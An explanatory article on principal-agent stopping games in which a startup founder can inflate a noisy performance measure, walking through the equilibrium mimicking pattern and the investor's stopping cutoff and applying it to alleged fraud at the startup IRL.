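# Principal-agent stopping games in which the agent can manipulate the performance measure

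## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

A principal-agent stopping game models a relationship that the principal (she) can end and the agent (he) wants to prolong. She does not know whether he is worth keeping, and she watches a noisy measure of his performance. He can push this measure up at some cost to himself, but doing so does not make him any more worth keeping. She must decide when to stop. She cannot do this with statistics alone, because the right moment depends on how much of the performance is genuine, which in turn depends on when the agent expects her to stop. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2022) solved a continuous-time version of this game, using ideas that economists and statisticians had developed over several decades.

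An investor who funds a startup usually knows less than the founder about whether the business can succeed. The founder benefits from the funding either way, so he wants it to continue even if the project is hopeless. The investor sees periodic reports on measures such as subscriber growth, patents and reviews. The working-paper version of *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) uses this as its leading case and gives examples of how firms can manipulate such reports. A ride-hailing platform that announces its number of users can inflate the figure with special promotions. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, and Theranos, an American blood-testing company, came under investigation for fabricating key performance data.

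The investor wants to keep funding a viable startup and stop funding one that isn't. The founder of a bad startup wants to stay funded for as long as he can, but inflating the report costs him something, so he prefers to do it only if it extends his funding. The investor's return depends on whether the business is viable, not on the reports themselves, so an early burst of subscribers matters to her only as evidence.

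### What the investor cannot see

Economists call the founder's knowledge of his own prospects his private type. It is either good or bad and it never changes. Inflating the report is a hidden action, which he chooses afresh at every moment. The investor observes neither. She observes the running total of reported performance, X, which the model treats as a steady drift plus random noise:

dX = drift × dt + σ × dB

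Here dt is a short time and the drift is the average rate at which performance accumulates. B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time counterpart of a random walk whose steps are independent and equally likely to go up or down. σ sets the size of the noise. A good startup has drift μ. A bad one has drift zero if the founder doesn't manipulate the report, and drift aμ if he imitates a good startup with intensity a, a number between 0 and 1. At a = 1, nobody could use the reports to tell a bad startup from a good one.

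Despite noise of this kind, anyone who watches for long enough can tell a good startup from a bad one that does not inflate. Over a period of length t, the gap between the two grows to μt, while the typical size of the noise grows only to σ√t. Measured in units of noise, the gap is therefore ψ√t, where ψ = μ/σ is the signal-to-noise ratio. If ψ is 1.5, the two are 1.5 standard deviations apart after one unit of time and 3 apart after four.

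### How her belief moves

The investor starts with some probability p that the startup is bad and revises it by Bayes' rule as reports come in. The revision is easiest to follow in odds, p/(1 − p). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the new data are if the startup is bad than if it is good. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each new piece of performance simply adds to the log-odds or subtracts from them. For the signal above, the change is

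d(log-odds) = −(ψ(1 − a)/σ) × (dX − ½(1 + a)μ dt)

which is a rearrangement of an equation that Ekmekci and colleagues use in their proofs. The second bracket compares actual performance with a benchmark halfway between what a good startup delivers, μ, and what the investor expects of a bad one, aμ. Performance above the benchmark lowers her suspicion, and performance below it raises her suspicion. The factor (1 − a) governs how much weight she gives to either. If she thinks bad founders imitate good ones closely, a strong report tells her little, and so does a weak one.

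In this equation, a is the investor's conjecture about what a bad founder does, since she cannot see what he actually does. *Dynamic Signaling in Wald Options* (Cetemen and Margaria, 2024), which studies a closely related game, points out that an agent cannot change how fast the observer learns by deviating from what she expects, because her conjecture fixes that speed. He can only shift the performance she interprets.

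The investor's conjecture affects how fast she learns. Suppose ψ is 1.5 and she begins at even odds. If she expects no inflation and the bad founder does none, her log-odds rise by 1.125 on average over one unit of time, enough to move p from 0.5 to about 0.76. If she expects him to imitate at half intensity and he does, the average rise is a quarter as large, enough to move p only to about 0.57.

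### Discounting and equilibrium

The founder and the investor both prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later. The model represents this with a discount rate r, so a payoff that arrives after time t is worth e^(−rt) of its face value. At r = 0.05, a payoff twenty units of time away is worth about 37 percent. A lower r means more patient players, which makes the founder more willing to give up some payoff today to inflate the performance measure and keep his funding later, and the investor more willing to wait for more evidence.

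To predict what the two will do, economists look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each is the best reply to the other. The investor needs some conjecture about inflation to interpret a report, so in equilibrium her conjecture must also match what is best for the bad founder to do.

This rules out perfect imitation, and it rules out zero inflation if the founder is patient. If the investor expects perfect imitation, reports carry no information and her belief doesn't change. The founder then has no reason to bear the cost of inflating, so her expectation is wrong. If she expects no inflation, her belief responds strongly to every report, and a founder who cares enough about the future will inflate, so she is wrong again. That second expectation is correct only if he is impatient. A patient bad founder must therefore imitate partially at beliefs where inflating is worthwhile.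 The investor knows the degree of imitation and allows for it, so her beliefs remain as accurate as the reports permit, but inflation makes the reports less informative. Ekmekci and colleagues look for a Markov equilibrium, in which both players' choices depend on the past only through the current belief p.

### When to stop if the signal is honest

Without manipulation, the investor faces a problem that the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, Wald (1945) proposed that an investigator first decide what risk of each kind of error to accept, then collect cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. On average, this takes considerably fewer observations than fixing the sample size beforehand (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Sequential analysis*). In the economic version of the problem, the decision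 maker weighs the loss from delay against the value of accuracy at every moment.

Ekström and Tolonen-Weckström (2024), in *Hiring and firing*, solve exactly the case of an employer who has taken on an employee at a high salary and watches the revenue he brings in, which the employee cannot manipulate. In their numerical example, a strong employee brings in 1.7 per unit of time on average and a weak one 1.4, against a salary of 1.5, with σ = 1 and r = 0.05. An employer who expected to learn nothing more would fire the employee once his expected revenue fell below his salary, which happens when the probability that he is weak passes the break-even belief, p\*\* = 2/3. An employer who goes on learning waits until that probability reaches the termination cutoff, p\*, which is about 5/6.

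Between those two beliefs, the principal keeps the agent even though she expects to lose money on him. At p = 3/4, for example, his expected revenue is 1.475, so she loses 0.025 per unit of time, or 0.5 in present value if she kept him forever. But the option to fire him later if revenue stays poor is worth about 0.64 at that belief, so keeping him is worth 0.14 to her, compared with zero for firing him now.

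The cutoff comes from a balance between these quantities. While the employer waits, the discount rate times the value of her position must equal the expected flow of profit plus a term for the value of learning. That last term contains the factor ψ²p²(1 − p)², so a sharper signal raises it, and it fades away as she approaches certainty in either direction. At the cutoff the value of waiting has to fall to zero, which is what firing yields, and it has to get there without a kink, since a kink would mean that she could do better by moving the cutoff. Put in odds, the solution of Ekström and Tolonen-Weckström becomes

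p\*/(1 − p\*) = (1 + 1/k) × p\*\*/(1 − p\*\*), where k = ½(√(1 + 8r/ψ²) − 1)

In the example k is 2/3, so the multiplier is 2.5, and break-even odds of 2 to 1 become firing odds of 5 to 1. Since the multiplier always exceeds one, the employer always fires at a belief above break-even. The cutoff is higher when she is more patient or her signal is clearer, and with a clear signal and plenty of patience she waits until she is nearly sure. Halving the noise raises the cutoff from 0.83 to about 0.92, while doubling the discount rate instead lowers it from 0.83 to about 0.79.

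### Where the strategic part comes from

The idea that a bad type might imitate a good one for the sake of its reputation goes back to two papers that were published side by side. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, took up a puzzle about a monopolist who faces a series of possible entrants and earns less by fighting an entrant than by sharing the market. The game theorist Reinhard Selten had shown that the monopolist would not fight even the early entrants, though one might expect it to do so to frighten off the rest. Fighting the last entrant is pointless because nobody is left to frighten. Everyone knows this, so fighting the one before is pointless too, and so on back to the first.

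Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the monopolist is "strong", a type that gains from fighting. A weak monopolist then has a reason to imitate the strong type by fighting, because conceding even once would reveal that it is weak. In their worked example, a one-in-ten chance that the monopolist is strong is enough to keep every entrant out until only three remain.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, independently arrived at the same behavior. Their entrants suspect that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. Later writers call such a player a commitment type. The good agent in the stopping game is one, because he delivers drift μ and makes no choices. Milgrom and Roberts also supplied the definition of reputation used in the later literature, which is the beliefs that others hold about a player's unknown characteristics.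 In the stopping game, the agent's reputation is 1 − p.

Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in "Managerial Incentive Problems" (1999), has no commitment type. At the start, nobody knows the manager's talent, not even the manager. The market infers it from output, so he works harder to raise the market's estimate. The market anticipates this and subtracts the effort it expects, so in equilibrium it is not fooled. He has to keep up the effort anyway, because if he eased off, the market would underestimate his talent. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (2018) corrects some mathematical errors in the paper and finds that the results are qualitatively the same. In the stopping game, as in Holmström's model, the observer anticipates the distortion, but the agent privately knows his type.

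*Reputation in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2011) combines a commitment type with Brownian noise. One large player, such as a firm or a government, faces a population of small players who see only a noisy signal of what it does. An earlier working paper, *Reputation Effects and Equilibrium Degeneracy in Continuous-Time Games* (Faingold and Sannikov, 2007), gives the example of a service provider that decides how much to invest in quality. If customers are certain that it is an ordinary profit-seeking firm, it invests nothing and they buy nothing, however patient it is. If they think it might be committed to full investment, a patient enough ordinary firm begins to imitate the committed one, but only at intermediate levels of reputation. The imitation is never perfect, because perfect imitation would make the signal uninformative and the firm would then gain nothing by imitating.

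Faingold and Sannikov's model already contains much of the stopping game, but it lacks a principal with a real decision to make about waiting. Each customer is too small to influence anything, so customers do what is best for them at the moment and never give something up now to learn something for later. The investor looks ahead and cannot undo her exit, so evidence that arrives before she exits is worth some sacrifice. Ekmekci and colleagues consider another difference more important, which is that the principal's payoff from stopping depends on the agent's type. The service provider's customers care about quality, so they benefit when the provider imitates the committed type and supplies more of it. An investor gains nothing when a bad startup imitates a good one, because the startup is as bad as before and the evidence against it is weaker.

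That changes how long she should wait. In the example that Ekmekci and colleagues plot, the principal gains as much from dropping a bad agent as she loses from dropping a good one, so her break-even belief is 0.5. If no agent inflated the measure (a = 0 in their equation for her value), she would wait until p reached about 0.67. When the bad type inflates it, she stops at about 0.57, because she learns less from each further period of waiting.

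## Describing a relationship as a stopping game

The cutoff of about 0.57 in that example follows from eight numbers, which Ekmekci and colleagues also use for most of their plots. Anyone applying the model to a real relationship has to find a counterpart for each number. The subscripts NI and I stand for "noninvestible" and "investible", the paper's names for the bad and good types.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
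|---|---|---|
| ψ | Signal-to-noise ratio, μ/σ | 1.5 |
| u | What a bad agent earns per unit of time while imitating fully | 1 |
| c | What full imitation costs him per unit of time | 1 |
| r1 | The agent's discount rate | 0.5 |
| r2 | The principal's discount rate | 0.5 |
| λ | Average number of chances to stop per unit of time | 2 |
| w_NI | The principal's payoff from stopping with a bad agent | 1 |
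| w_I | The principal's payoff from stopping with a good agent | −1 |

The good type's drift μ and the noise σ have no rows because only their ratio, ψ, affects what either player does. Any unit of time works if it is used throughout. Suppose viable startups gain on average 3,000 more subscribers a month than unviable ones that report honestly, and monthly figures have a standard deviation of 2,000. Then ψ is 1.5 if the unit is a month and about 5.2 if it is a year, because the gap grows twelvefold but the noise grows only by the square root of twelve. The discount rates and λ also grow twelvefold.

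### What each side stands to gain

While the relationship lasts, the bad agent earns u + (1 − a)c per unit of time. He earns u + c if he doesn't imitate the good agent at all and u if he imitates fully. One can also read a as a probability, so that an agent with a = 0.5 acts exactly like a good one half of the time. Once the relationship ends, he gets zero, which represents his next-best option. A founder's u should therefore include only what he gets beyond what he could earn elsewhere.

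Ekmekci and colleagues multiply the agent's earnings by his discount rate, so that a constant stream of 1 that lasts forever is worth 1. With the values in the table, a bad agent would get 2 from staying forever without imitating, 1 from staying forever with full imitation, and 0 from dismissal. He would therefore rather imitate fully than lose the relationship, but he would prefer to keep it without imitating.

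The principal receives nothing while she continues. When she stops, she receives w_NI if the agent is bad and w_I, a negative amount, if he is good. If she believes he is bad with probability p, her expected payoff from stopping is p × w_NI + (1 − p) × w_I. This is zero at the break-even belief p\*\* = −w_I/(w_NI − w_I), or 0.5 with these values. Neither the reported performance X nor the mimicking intensity a appears in her payoff. Delay lowers her payoff only because she discounts the future. If she is certain that the agent is bad, dropping him now is worth 1, but waiting for her next chance to drop him is worth only λ/(λ + r2) = 0.8.

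### Translating a venture investment

Investors don't receive a lump sum for abandoning a startup, so Ekmekci and colleagues derive w_NI and w_I from a more familiar arrangement. The investor pays to keep the startup going until a revealing event, such as a product launch, shows whether the business is viable. The event arrives at random at rate δ and ends the relationship. The investor then receives π if the startup is viable and nothing if it isn't. Before the event, she can leave with a payoff of zero whenever she gets a chance to stop.

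Let k be what she pays per unit of time and ρ her discount rate in this original arrangement. If she never walks away, a bad startup is worth −k/(ρ + δ) to her, and a good one is worth (δπ − k)/(ρ + δ). The event rate δ is added to the discount rate because a payment due at time t is worth less both because it comes late and because the event may end the relationship before then. The agent's discount rate also increases by δ for the same reason.

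If she walks away, she gets zero instead of either of those values. Compared with funding the startup to the end, dropping a bad one gains her w_NI = k/(ρ + δ). Dropping a good one loses her (δπ − k)/(ρ + δ), so w_I = −(δπ − k)/(ρ + δ). The model measures all payoffs relative to funding the startup to the end. This doesn't change her decisions, because for each type it shifts the value of every plan by the same amount.

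The values in the table correspond, for example, to original discount rates of 0.25 for both players, a revealing event at rate 0.25, spending of 0.5 per unit of time and a success payoff of 4. The event takes four units of time on average to arrive, so with λ = 2 the investor can expect about eight chances to stop before it. Adding the event's rate to each discount rate gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the investor never stops, the present value of her spending is 0.5/0.5 = 1. The expected success payoff from a good startup has a present value of 0.25 × 4/0.5 = 2. Funding a good startup to the end earns her 1 and funding a bad one loses her 1, so w_I = −1 and w_NI = 1.

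The published formulas can mislead on one point. They contain a cost b, which Ekmekci and colleagues call a flow cost, but it enters only as ρ × b:

w_NI = ρb/(ρ + δ) and w_I = (ρb − δπ)/(ρ + δ)

The investor therefore pays ρb per unit of time, and b is the present value of paying that amount forever. In the example, b is 2, although she spends only 0.5 per unit of time. The difference matters when filling in the formulas from a set of accounts, because if she spent 2 per unit of time, w_I would be +2, and she would want to drop even a startup that she knew to be good.

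In this translation, the break-even belief is the belief at which the expected flow of success payoffs, (1 − p)δπ, just covers the investor's spending, k, so p\*\* = 1 − k/(δπ). If success paid 10 instead of 4, w_I would fall to −4 and p\*\* would rise to 0.8. The investor would then keep funding a startup that was probably bad, as long as her belief stayed below 0.8, even if she expected to learn nothing more about it.

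### Checking the assumptions against a case

Ekmekci and colleagues list four essential ingredients of the model:

- Only the agent knows his type, and whichever type he is, he wants the relationship to last.
- The principal is trying to learn the type, and prefers to stop with a bad agent and continue with a good one.
- A bad agent can pay to raise the drift of a noisy measure and so imitate a good agent's performance.
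- The measure informs the principal but doesn't pay her.

The case of IRL, an American social media startup, suggests how to check them. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2024), alleges in a civil complaint that IRL's founder spent about $5.7 million of the company's money between September 2019 and April 2021 on "incent" advertisements, which offer people an unrelated reward, such as extra lives in a game, for downloading an app. According to the complaint, he presented the resulting growth as organic and sold investors about $170 million of stock in 2021. A grand jury later indicted him over the same funding round (US Justice Department, *Former Silicon Valley CEO Charged with Fraud and Obstruction of Justice*, 2025). These are allegations, not court findings.

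We can judge whether an agent wants the relationship to last by what he would lose if it ended. The SEC alleges that IRL's founder charged millions of dollars in personal expenses to company credit cards and raised his own salary from about $400,000 to about $1 million without telling the board. Benefits like these would give him a strong reason to stay. His private type is harder to establish. In the model, the agent knows whether the business can succeed. A founder knows what he spends on advertising, but he may buy downloads and sincerely believe that real users will follow. Retention figures that he had seen and withheld, for example, would be better evidence of his type. If he is as uncertain about his prospects as the investor is, Holmström's career-concerns model fits better.

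The principal's preferences are easier to check. If she would act the same way after being told the agent's type today, she has nothing to gain from learning it. IRL's investors had paid for their shares up front, so they couldn't cut off funding month by month, but their representatives sat on the board. A committee of the board removed the founder in April 2023, and the board later decided to wind down the company. For the investors, w_NI would have been whatever an earlier closure could save, such as unspent cash, rather than a stream of future payments.

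Manipulation has to be possible, hidden and costly to the agent himself. The complaint gives ample evidence that it was possible, since incent advertisements can produce downloads for less than $1 each, while ordinary online advertising can cost $5 to $7 per download. To hide the spending, the founder allegedly paid the advertising platform through acquaintances and later had an agency label 90 percent of its charges as infrastructure. As a result, the board's financial reports for 2021 showed about $4.2 million of spending on growth, when the true figure was more than $14.2 million. An investor who had seen the true figure could have discounted the downloads.

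The investors seem to have trusted these reports more than the model's principal would, since she allows for inflation she can't see. According to the SEC, one investor remarked approvingly that IRL had "spent virtually zero on marketing".

IRL fits the model less well on cost. In the model the agent bears c himself, but the founder was spending the company's money, so investors bore much of the expense. His own cost would have been the trouble of concealment, the risk of penalties and whatever else he could have done with the cash. That may be small relative to u, and a smaller c makes imitation attractive to less patient agents as well. The cost also depends on the measure, so an investor who wants to estimate c must do so for the particular figure she watches. Continued use was probably more expensive to fake than downloads, because people who download an app for an unrelated reward are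 less likely to become long-term users.

The last ingredient fails if the principal would pay for a higher reading even when she already knew the agent's type. She would pay for higher revenue, which in Ekström and Tolonen-Weckström's firing problem is both the evidence about the employee and the employer's income, but not for downloads that people made to get extra lives in a game. The ingredient also fails if the agent manipulates at the company's expense, because the investor then loses money as well as information. Ekmekci and colleagues report that their description of the equilibrium still holds if the principal's payoff depends to some extent on the agent's action, but their working paper leaves out the analysis. They consider it reasonable to assume no such dependence for startups because performance in the initial financing period contributes little to an investor's return.

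IRL also shows that a principal may act on evidence other than the performance measure. The committee removed the founder after it discovered the personal expenses, before reported users collapsed. A forensic analysis then found that 95 percent of the users with detailed usage data were likely bots. In the model, the performance measure is the principal's only source of information, so anyone applying the model to such a case has to treat an expense audit as outside the game.

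### Why the chances to stop arrive at random

The principal can end the relationship only when a chance to do so arrives. Chances follow a Poisson process, which means one is equally likely to come at any moment, however long ago the last one came. With an arrival rate of λ = 2, she waits half a unit of time on average for the next chance, and the probability that a whole unit passes without one is about 13.5 percent. She may let a chance go by, but once she ends the relationship she can't reverse the decision.

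This is partly for realism. A venture investor may need a board meeting to withdraw funding, or may have to wait for someone to buy her shares. Law Insider's *Board Matters* reproduces a clause from 30 contracts, including investors' rights agreements, under which the board meets at least quarterly unless a majority of directors decides otherwise. Quarterly meetings alone would put λ at about 4 per year.

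Quarterly meetings, however, follow a schedule, and an agent who knows the date of a decision can save his effort for the days before it. The Justice Department alleges that IRL's founder did something like this when he asked a vendor for a "big burst" of advertisements for "a few days" ahead of the funding round. An agent in the model couldn't time his effort that way, because the expected wait for the next chance is always the same. Random arrival therefore suits a fixed review calendar less well than it suits cases in which the delay depends on things the agent can't foresee, such as the search for a buyer.

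The other reason is technical. If the principal could stop at any instant, she would do so as soon as her belief passed the cutoff. The theory would still have to specify what a bad agent does at higher beliefs, but his choice there would have no consequences, since he would expect to be gone in the next instant whatever he did. Several choices would then be consistent with equilibrium. With random chances to stop, a relationship can continue past the cutoff for a while and even recover. Every belief strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore occur in play, and at each of them the agent has something to gain or lose. None of the main results requires long delays, according to Ekmekci and colleagues, because each holds either at every λ or whenever λ is large enough.

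### A good agent with no choices to make

The good agent makes no choices, so after a run of bad luck he can't work harder, advertise more or explain himself, and the principal may drop him. Real founders of viable startups would do all of these things.

Ekmekci and colleagues show that their equilibrium survives if the good type can choose his drift at no cost, since performing worse would only hurt his reputation. But it is no longer the only equilibrium. In another, both types choose zero drift and the principal ignores the measure. Neither type gains by performing better if she ignores it, and she learns nothing from it because both types perform alike.

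The simpler model doesn't cover a good agent who must take costly actions to perform better. Cetemen and Margaria let both types take such actions and point out that one type may then want to imitate the other, while the other wants to distinguish itself. In their promotion example, the extra effort makes performance more informative. Before using the simpler model, a principal should therefore ask what a good agent would do after a bad quarter. If he too would take costly actions to improve his numbers, μ is partly his choice, and past records of good agents reflect the pressure they faced then, which may differ from the pressure she puts on them now.

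## Predicting the manipulation and setting the cutoff

When a relationship fits the model, the principal needs to know how fully a bad agent will imitate a good one at each belief, and the cutoff belief at which she should stop. Each answer depends on the other, so Ekmekci and colleagues solve for both together. They find how a bad agent responds to any given cutoff, then look for the cutoff that is best for the principal given that response.

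### How fast the belief moves

The principal compares each bit of performance with what she expected. A good agent delivers μ per unit of time and she thinks a bad one delivers aμ, so on average she expects μ(1 − p + pa). Her surprise, measured in units of noise, is

dS = (dX − μ(1 − p + pa) dt)/σ

and her belief that he is bad changes by

dp = −ψ(1 − a)p(1 − p) dS

The factor in front of dS is the volatility of her belief. It is largest near even odds and shrinks as she approaches certainty in either direction. With ψ = 1.5 and even odds, the volatility is 0.375 if bad agents don't mimic. A typical surprise over 0.01 units of time is 0.1, which moves her belief by about 0.04. If she expects bad agents to mimic at half intensity, her belief moves half as far.

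The principal does not expect her belief to trend up or down. If she expected to be more suspicious tomorrow, she would already have reason to be more suspicious today. The actual trend depends on the agent's type and is easiest to see in log-odds, z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues show in *Online Appendix for “Learning from Manipulable Signals”* that z rises at an average rate of ½ψ²(1 − a)² against a bad agent who does what the principal expects, and falls at the same rate against a good one.

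### Why a bad agent never mimics fully

If the principal expected full mimicking at some belief, her belief would stay there forever, and a bad agent would have no reason to put effort into mimicking. Lemma 1 of Ekmekci et al. strengthens this familiar argument in two ways.

The first is that the mimicking intensity always stays below some ceiling that is itself less than 1, however certain the principal becomes. When she is almost sure that the agent is bad, she will stop at her next chance almost whatever he does. If he never mimics, he earns u + c until then, which is worth (u + c) × r1/(r1 + λ), or 0.4 with the values used so far. If he mimicked at more than half intensity, he would get less than 0.3. When she is almost sure that he is good, dismissal is so remote that he would be giving up earnings for protection he doesn't need.

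The second is a proof that every belief strictly between 0 and 1 can occur while the relationship lasts. If the belief could never rise past some level below the principal's cutoff, the agent would be safe from dismissal and wouldn't mimic. A run of poor performance would then carry the belief past that level.

### What one more unit of mimicking is worth to him

Let v(z) be the bad agent's expected payoff when the principal's log-odds are z. It falls as z rises, because he comes closer to dismissal. Let ã be the intensity he actually chooses, which may differ from the intensity a that she expects. From his point of view, her log-odds then drift at the rate

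ψ²(1 − a) × [1 − ã − ½(1 − a)]

If he raises ã slightly, the drift falls by ψ²(1 − a) for each unit of extra mimicking. Each unit of log-odds he avoids is worth −v′(z) to him, where v′ is the slope of v, so the benefit per unit of extra mimicking is ψ²(1 − a) × (−v′(z)). The cost is r1c, which includes the discount rate because the model multiplies all his earnings by it.

Neither the benefit nor the cost depends on ã. Given what the principal expects, he wants to mimic fully if the benefit is larger and not at all if the cost is larger, and only when they are equal is he willing to do something in between. Her expectation does the adjusting. If she expects more mimicking, she reacts less to the measure, and the benefit falls. In equilibrium she expects just enough to leave him indifferent, unless the cost exceeds the benefit even when she expects none. Both cases fit into one formula:

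a = 1 − r1c / max{r1c, −ψ²v′(z)}

Suppose the principal in the example expected no mimicking. One unit of log-odds at the cutoff would then reduce the agent's payoff by about 0.46, calculated from the formulas in Ekmekci and colleagues. The benefit of mimicking would be 2.25 × 0.46, or about 1.03, and the cost only 0.5, so he would mimic and her expectation would be wrong. In equilibrium, she has to expect enough mimicking to make her belief move slowly.

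### How patient he has to be

Theorem 1, the paper's main description of the equilibrium, shows that there is exactly one Markov equilibrium in which strategies and payoffs vary smoothly with the belief p. The principal continues while p is below a cutoff p\* and stops at her first chance when p is above it. A bad agent never mimics if his discount rate r1 is at least a threshold r\*. If r1 is lower, he mimics at intermediate beliefs, with an intensity that rises with p up to p\* and falls above it.

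The threshold is the solution of

r\*(√(1 + 8r\*/ψ²) + √(1 + 8(r\* + λ)/ψ²)) + λ(√(1 + 8r\*/ψ²) + 1) = 4λ(u/c + 1)

At this discount rate, a bad agent whom nobody expects to mimic is indifferent between starting to mimic and not at the cutoff, where he has the most to gain from it. In the example, r\* is about 1.47, at which an agent values a payoff one unit of time away at only 23 percent of its face value. The agent in the example has a discount rate of 0.5 and values that payoff at 61 percent, so he is easily patient enough to mimic.

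The threshold rises with u/c, ψ and λ, and a change in the cost can move it a lot. If c were 0.1 instead of 1, r\* would be about 7, so even a founder who cared about little beyond the next few weeks might inflate his reports if someone else bore most of the expense.

The equation doesn't include the principal's payoffs or her discount rate. These affect where she sets the cutoff, but in log-odds the agent's problem is the same wherever the cutoff is. If she moves it, his whole pattern of mimicking moves by the same amount. The online appendix calls this translation invariance, and it is useful again in finding p\*.

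### Good, intermediate and bad reputations

With the values in the example, Ekmekci and colleagues report that a bad agent starts to mimic when p passes 0.195, mimics most at p\* = 0.565 and gives up at 0.633. Solving their equations again gives 0.193, 0.563 and 0.632. These differences are too small to matter in any application. The table below uses the recalculated figures.

| Belief p | Mimicking intensity a | Volatility of the belief | Volatility if nobody mimicked |
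|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.563 (cutoff) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

While his reputation is good, a bad agent doesn't mimic a good one, because dismissal is a long way off. The principal's suspicion can grow for some time before it threatens him, and meanwhile he saves the cost of mimicking.

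As p rises through the intermediate range, the agent mimics more, which Ekmekci and colleagues call the "scramble-to-rescue" effect. In this example, mimicking increases steeply enough to raise average performance even as the principal becomes more suspicious.

Above the cutoff, the principal will stop at her next chance, but good luck before then could bring p back below it. Just above p\*, that possibility makes mimicking worthwhile for the agent. By p = 0.6 he has cut his mimicking by more than half, and beyond 0.632 he stops mimicking and pursues his immediate gain until she ends the relationship.

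Mimicking peaks exactly at the cutoff because a small change in the belief matters most to the agent there. In the online appendix's terms, v is concave below the cutoff and convex above it, so it is steepest at the cutoff, and by the formula for a, mimicking is greatest where v is steepest. The principal's decision also explains the peak. Near the cutoff, it is so sensitive to her belief that an agent would mimic fully if the belief also responded strongly to performance. The belief responds weakly enough to prevent this only if mimicking is heavy, because she expects the mimicking and discounts performance accordingly.

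The measure is therefore least informative to the principal just when she is deciding whether to stop. At the cutoff, her belief is about a sixth as volatile as it would be if nobody mimicked. Since the average drift of the log-odds depends on the square of 1 − a, evidence accumulates about a thirty-sixth as fast.

### Calculating the pattern

Someone who has estimated the eight numbers can reproduce these results in five steps.

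1. Solve the equation for r\* and compare it with r1. If r1 is at least r\*, set a = 0 at every belief and go to the last step.
2. Calculate v_L, the agent's value at the belief where he starts to mimic, and v_R, his value at the belief where he gives up.
3. Find v\*, his value at the cutoff.
4. Use v\* to place the beliefs where mimicking starts and ends relative to the cutoff.
5. Find the cutoff from the principal's problem.

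The second step needs only the formulas

v_L = u + c × (3 − √(1 + 8r1/ψ²))/4

v_R = (r1/(r1 + λ)) × [u + c × (3 + √(1 + 8(r1 + λ)/ψ²))/4]

which give v_L = 1.333 and v_R = 0.507 in the example.

The third step uses the fact that the intensity can't jump at the cutoff. Ekmekci and colleagues solve the agent's problem separately below and above the cutoff, which gives two formulas for the intensity there. The correct cutoff, v\*, is the value at which the two formulas agree. As the cutoff rises from v_R to v_L, the first formula gives less mimicking and the second gives more, so they agree exactly once. You can find v\* by trial and error in a spreadsheet.

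The two formulas have the same form. Let φ be the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Convert the agent's value v\* into a score x by subtracting a base and dividing by a scale, and convert v_L or v_R into a score x₀ in the same way. Then calculate

D = sφ(x₀) + Φ(x₀) − Φ(x) and a = 1 − sφ(x)/D

with the entries from the table.

| | Below the cutoff | Above the cutoff |
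|---|---|---|
| s | √(2r1)/ψ = 0.667 | √(2(r1 + λ))/ψ = 1.491 |
| Base | u = 1 | u × r1/(r1 + λ) = 0.2 |
| Scale | cs/2 = 0.333 | (cs/2) × r1/(r1 + λ) = 0.149 |
| x₀ | 1.000 (from v_L) | 2.061 (from v_R) |
| x at v\* = 0.632 | −1.103 | 2.899 |
| D | 0.868 | 0.0533 |
| a | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| sφ(x₀)/D | 0.186 | 1.333 |

Both columns give a peak intensity of 0.833 when v\* is 0.632. A bad agent's position at the cutoff is therefore worth a little under a third of the 2 he would get from staying forever without mimicking.

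The last row completes the fourth step. Multiplying the odds at the cutoff by 0.186 gives the odds at which the agent starts to mimic, and multiplying them by 1.333 gives the odds at which he stops. He therefore starts long before the cutoff and stops soon after it. The multipliers don't depend on the principal's payoffs, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the cutoff.

### Why the principal uses a single cutoff

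Let R(p) = p × w_NI + (1 − p) × w_I be the principal's expected payoff from stopping now, and W(p) the value of her position when she has no chance to stop at the moment. At each belief, W satisfies

r2W = ½ψ²(1 − a)²p²(1 − p)²W″ + λ × max{R − W, 0}

The left side is the return she needs on her position to be willing to wait. The first term on the right is her gain from learning, which grows with the square of the belief's volatility and with the curvature of W. The second term is the rate at which chances to stop arrive, times her gain from using one. When W exceeds R, she does not stop even if she has the chance.

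Lemma 2 shows that she lets chances go below a single cutoff and takes them above it. Suppose instead that she waited at beliefs between 0.6 and 0.7 and stopped on either side. Starting from 0.65, she would wait until her belief reached 0.6 or 0.7, where she would be indifferent about stopping. But R is a straight line in p and her belief has no trend, so the average of R at those two points, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one, equals R at 0.65. Waiting would give her the same expected payoff later, which is worse. So no such interval of waiting can exist above a belief at which she is willing to stop.

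The cutoff also has simple bounds. The lower bound is the break-even belief p\*\*, below which stopping has a negative expected payoff. Above the upper bound, stopping at once is worth more than stopping later, even if the principal could then be certain of dropping only bad agents, because she would have to wait for another chance to stop. In the example, the bounds are 0.5 and 0.9, so the equation is still needed to find the cutoff between them.

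### Finding the cutoff

We first consider a measure that the agent does not manipulate. Dividing the principal's payoffs by the probability that the agent is good makes her payoff from stopping equal to w_NI times the amount by which the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed the break-even odds. This is the payoff of a call option, the right to buy an asset at a fixed price, with the odds as the asset's price and the break-even odds as the fixed price. She can exercise the option only when she has a chance to stop.

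Hobson (2020), in *The shape of the value function under Poisson optimal stopping*, reproduces a solution by Paul Dupuis and Hui Wang for an option whose owner can exercise it only at such random moments. In the terms of the stopping game, it becomes

p\*/(1 − p\*) = [1 + λ/((r2 + λ)g + r2h − λ)] × p\*\*/(1 − p\*\*)

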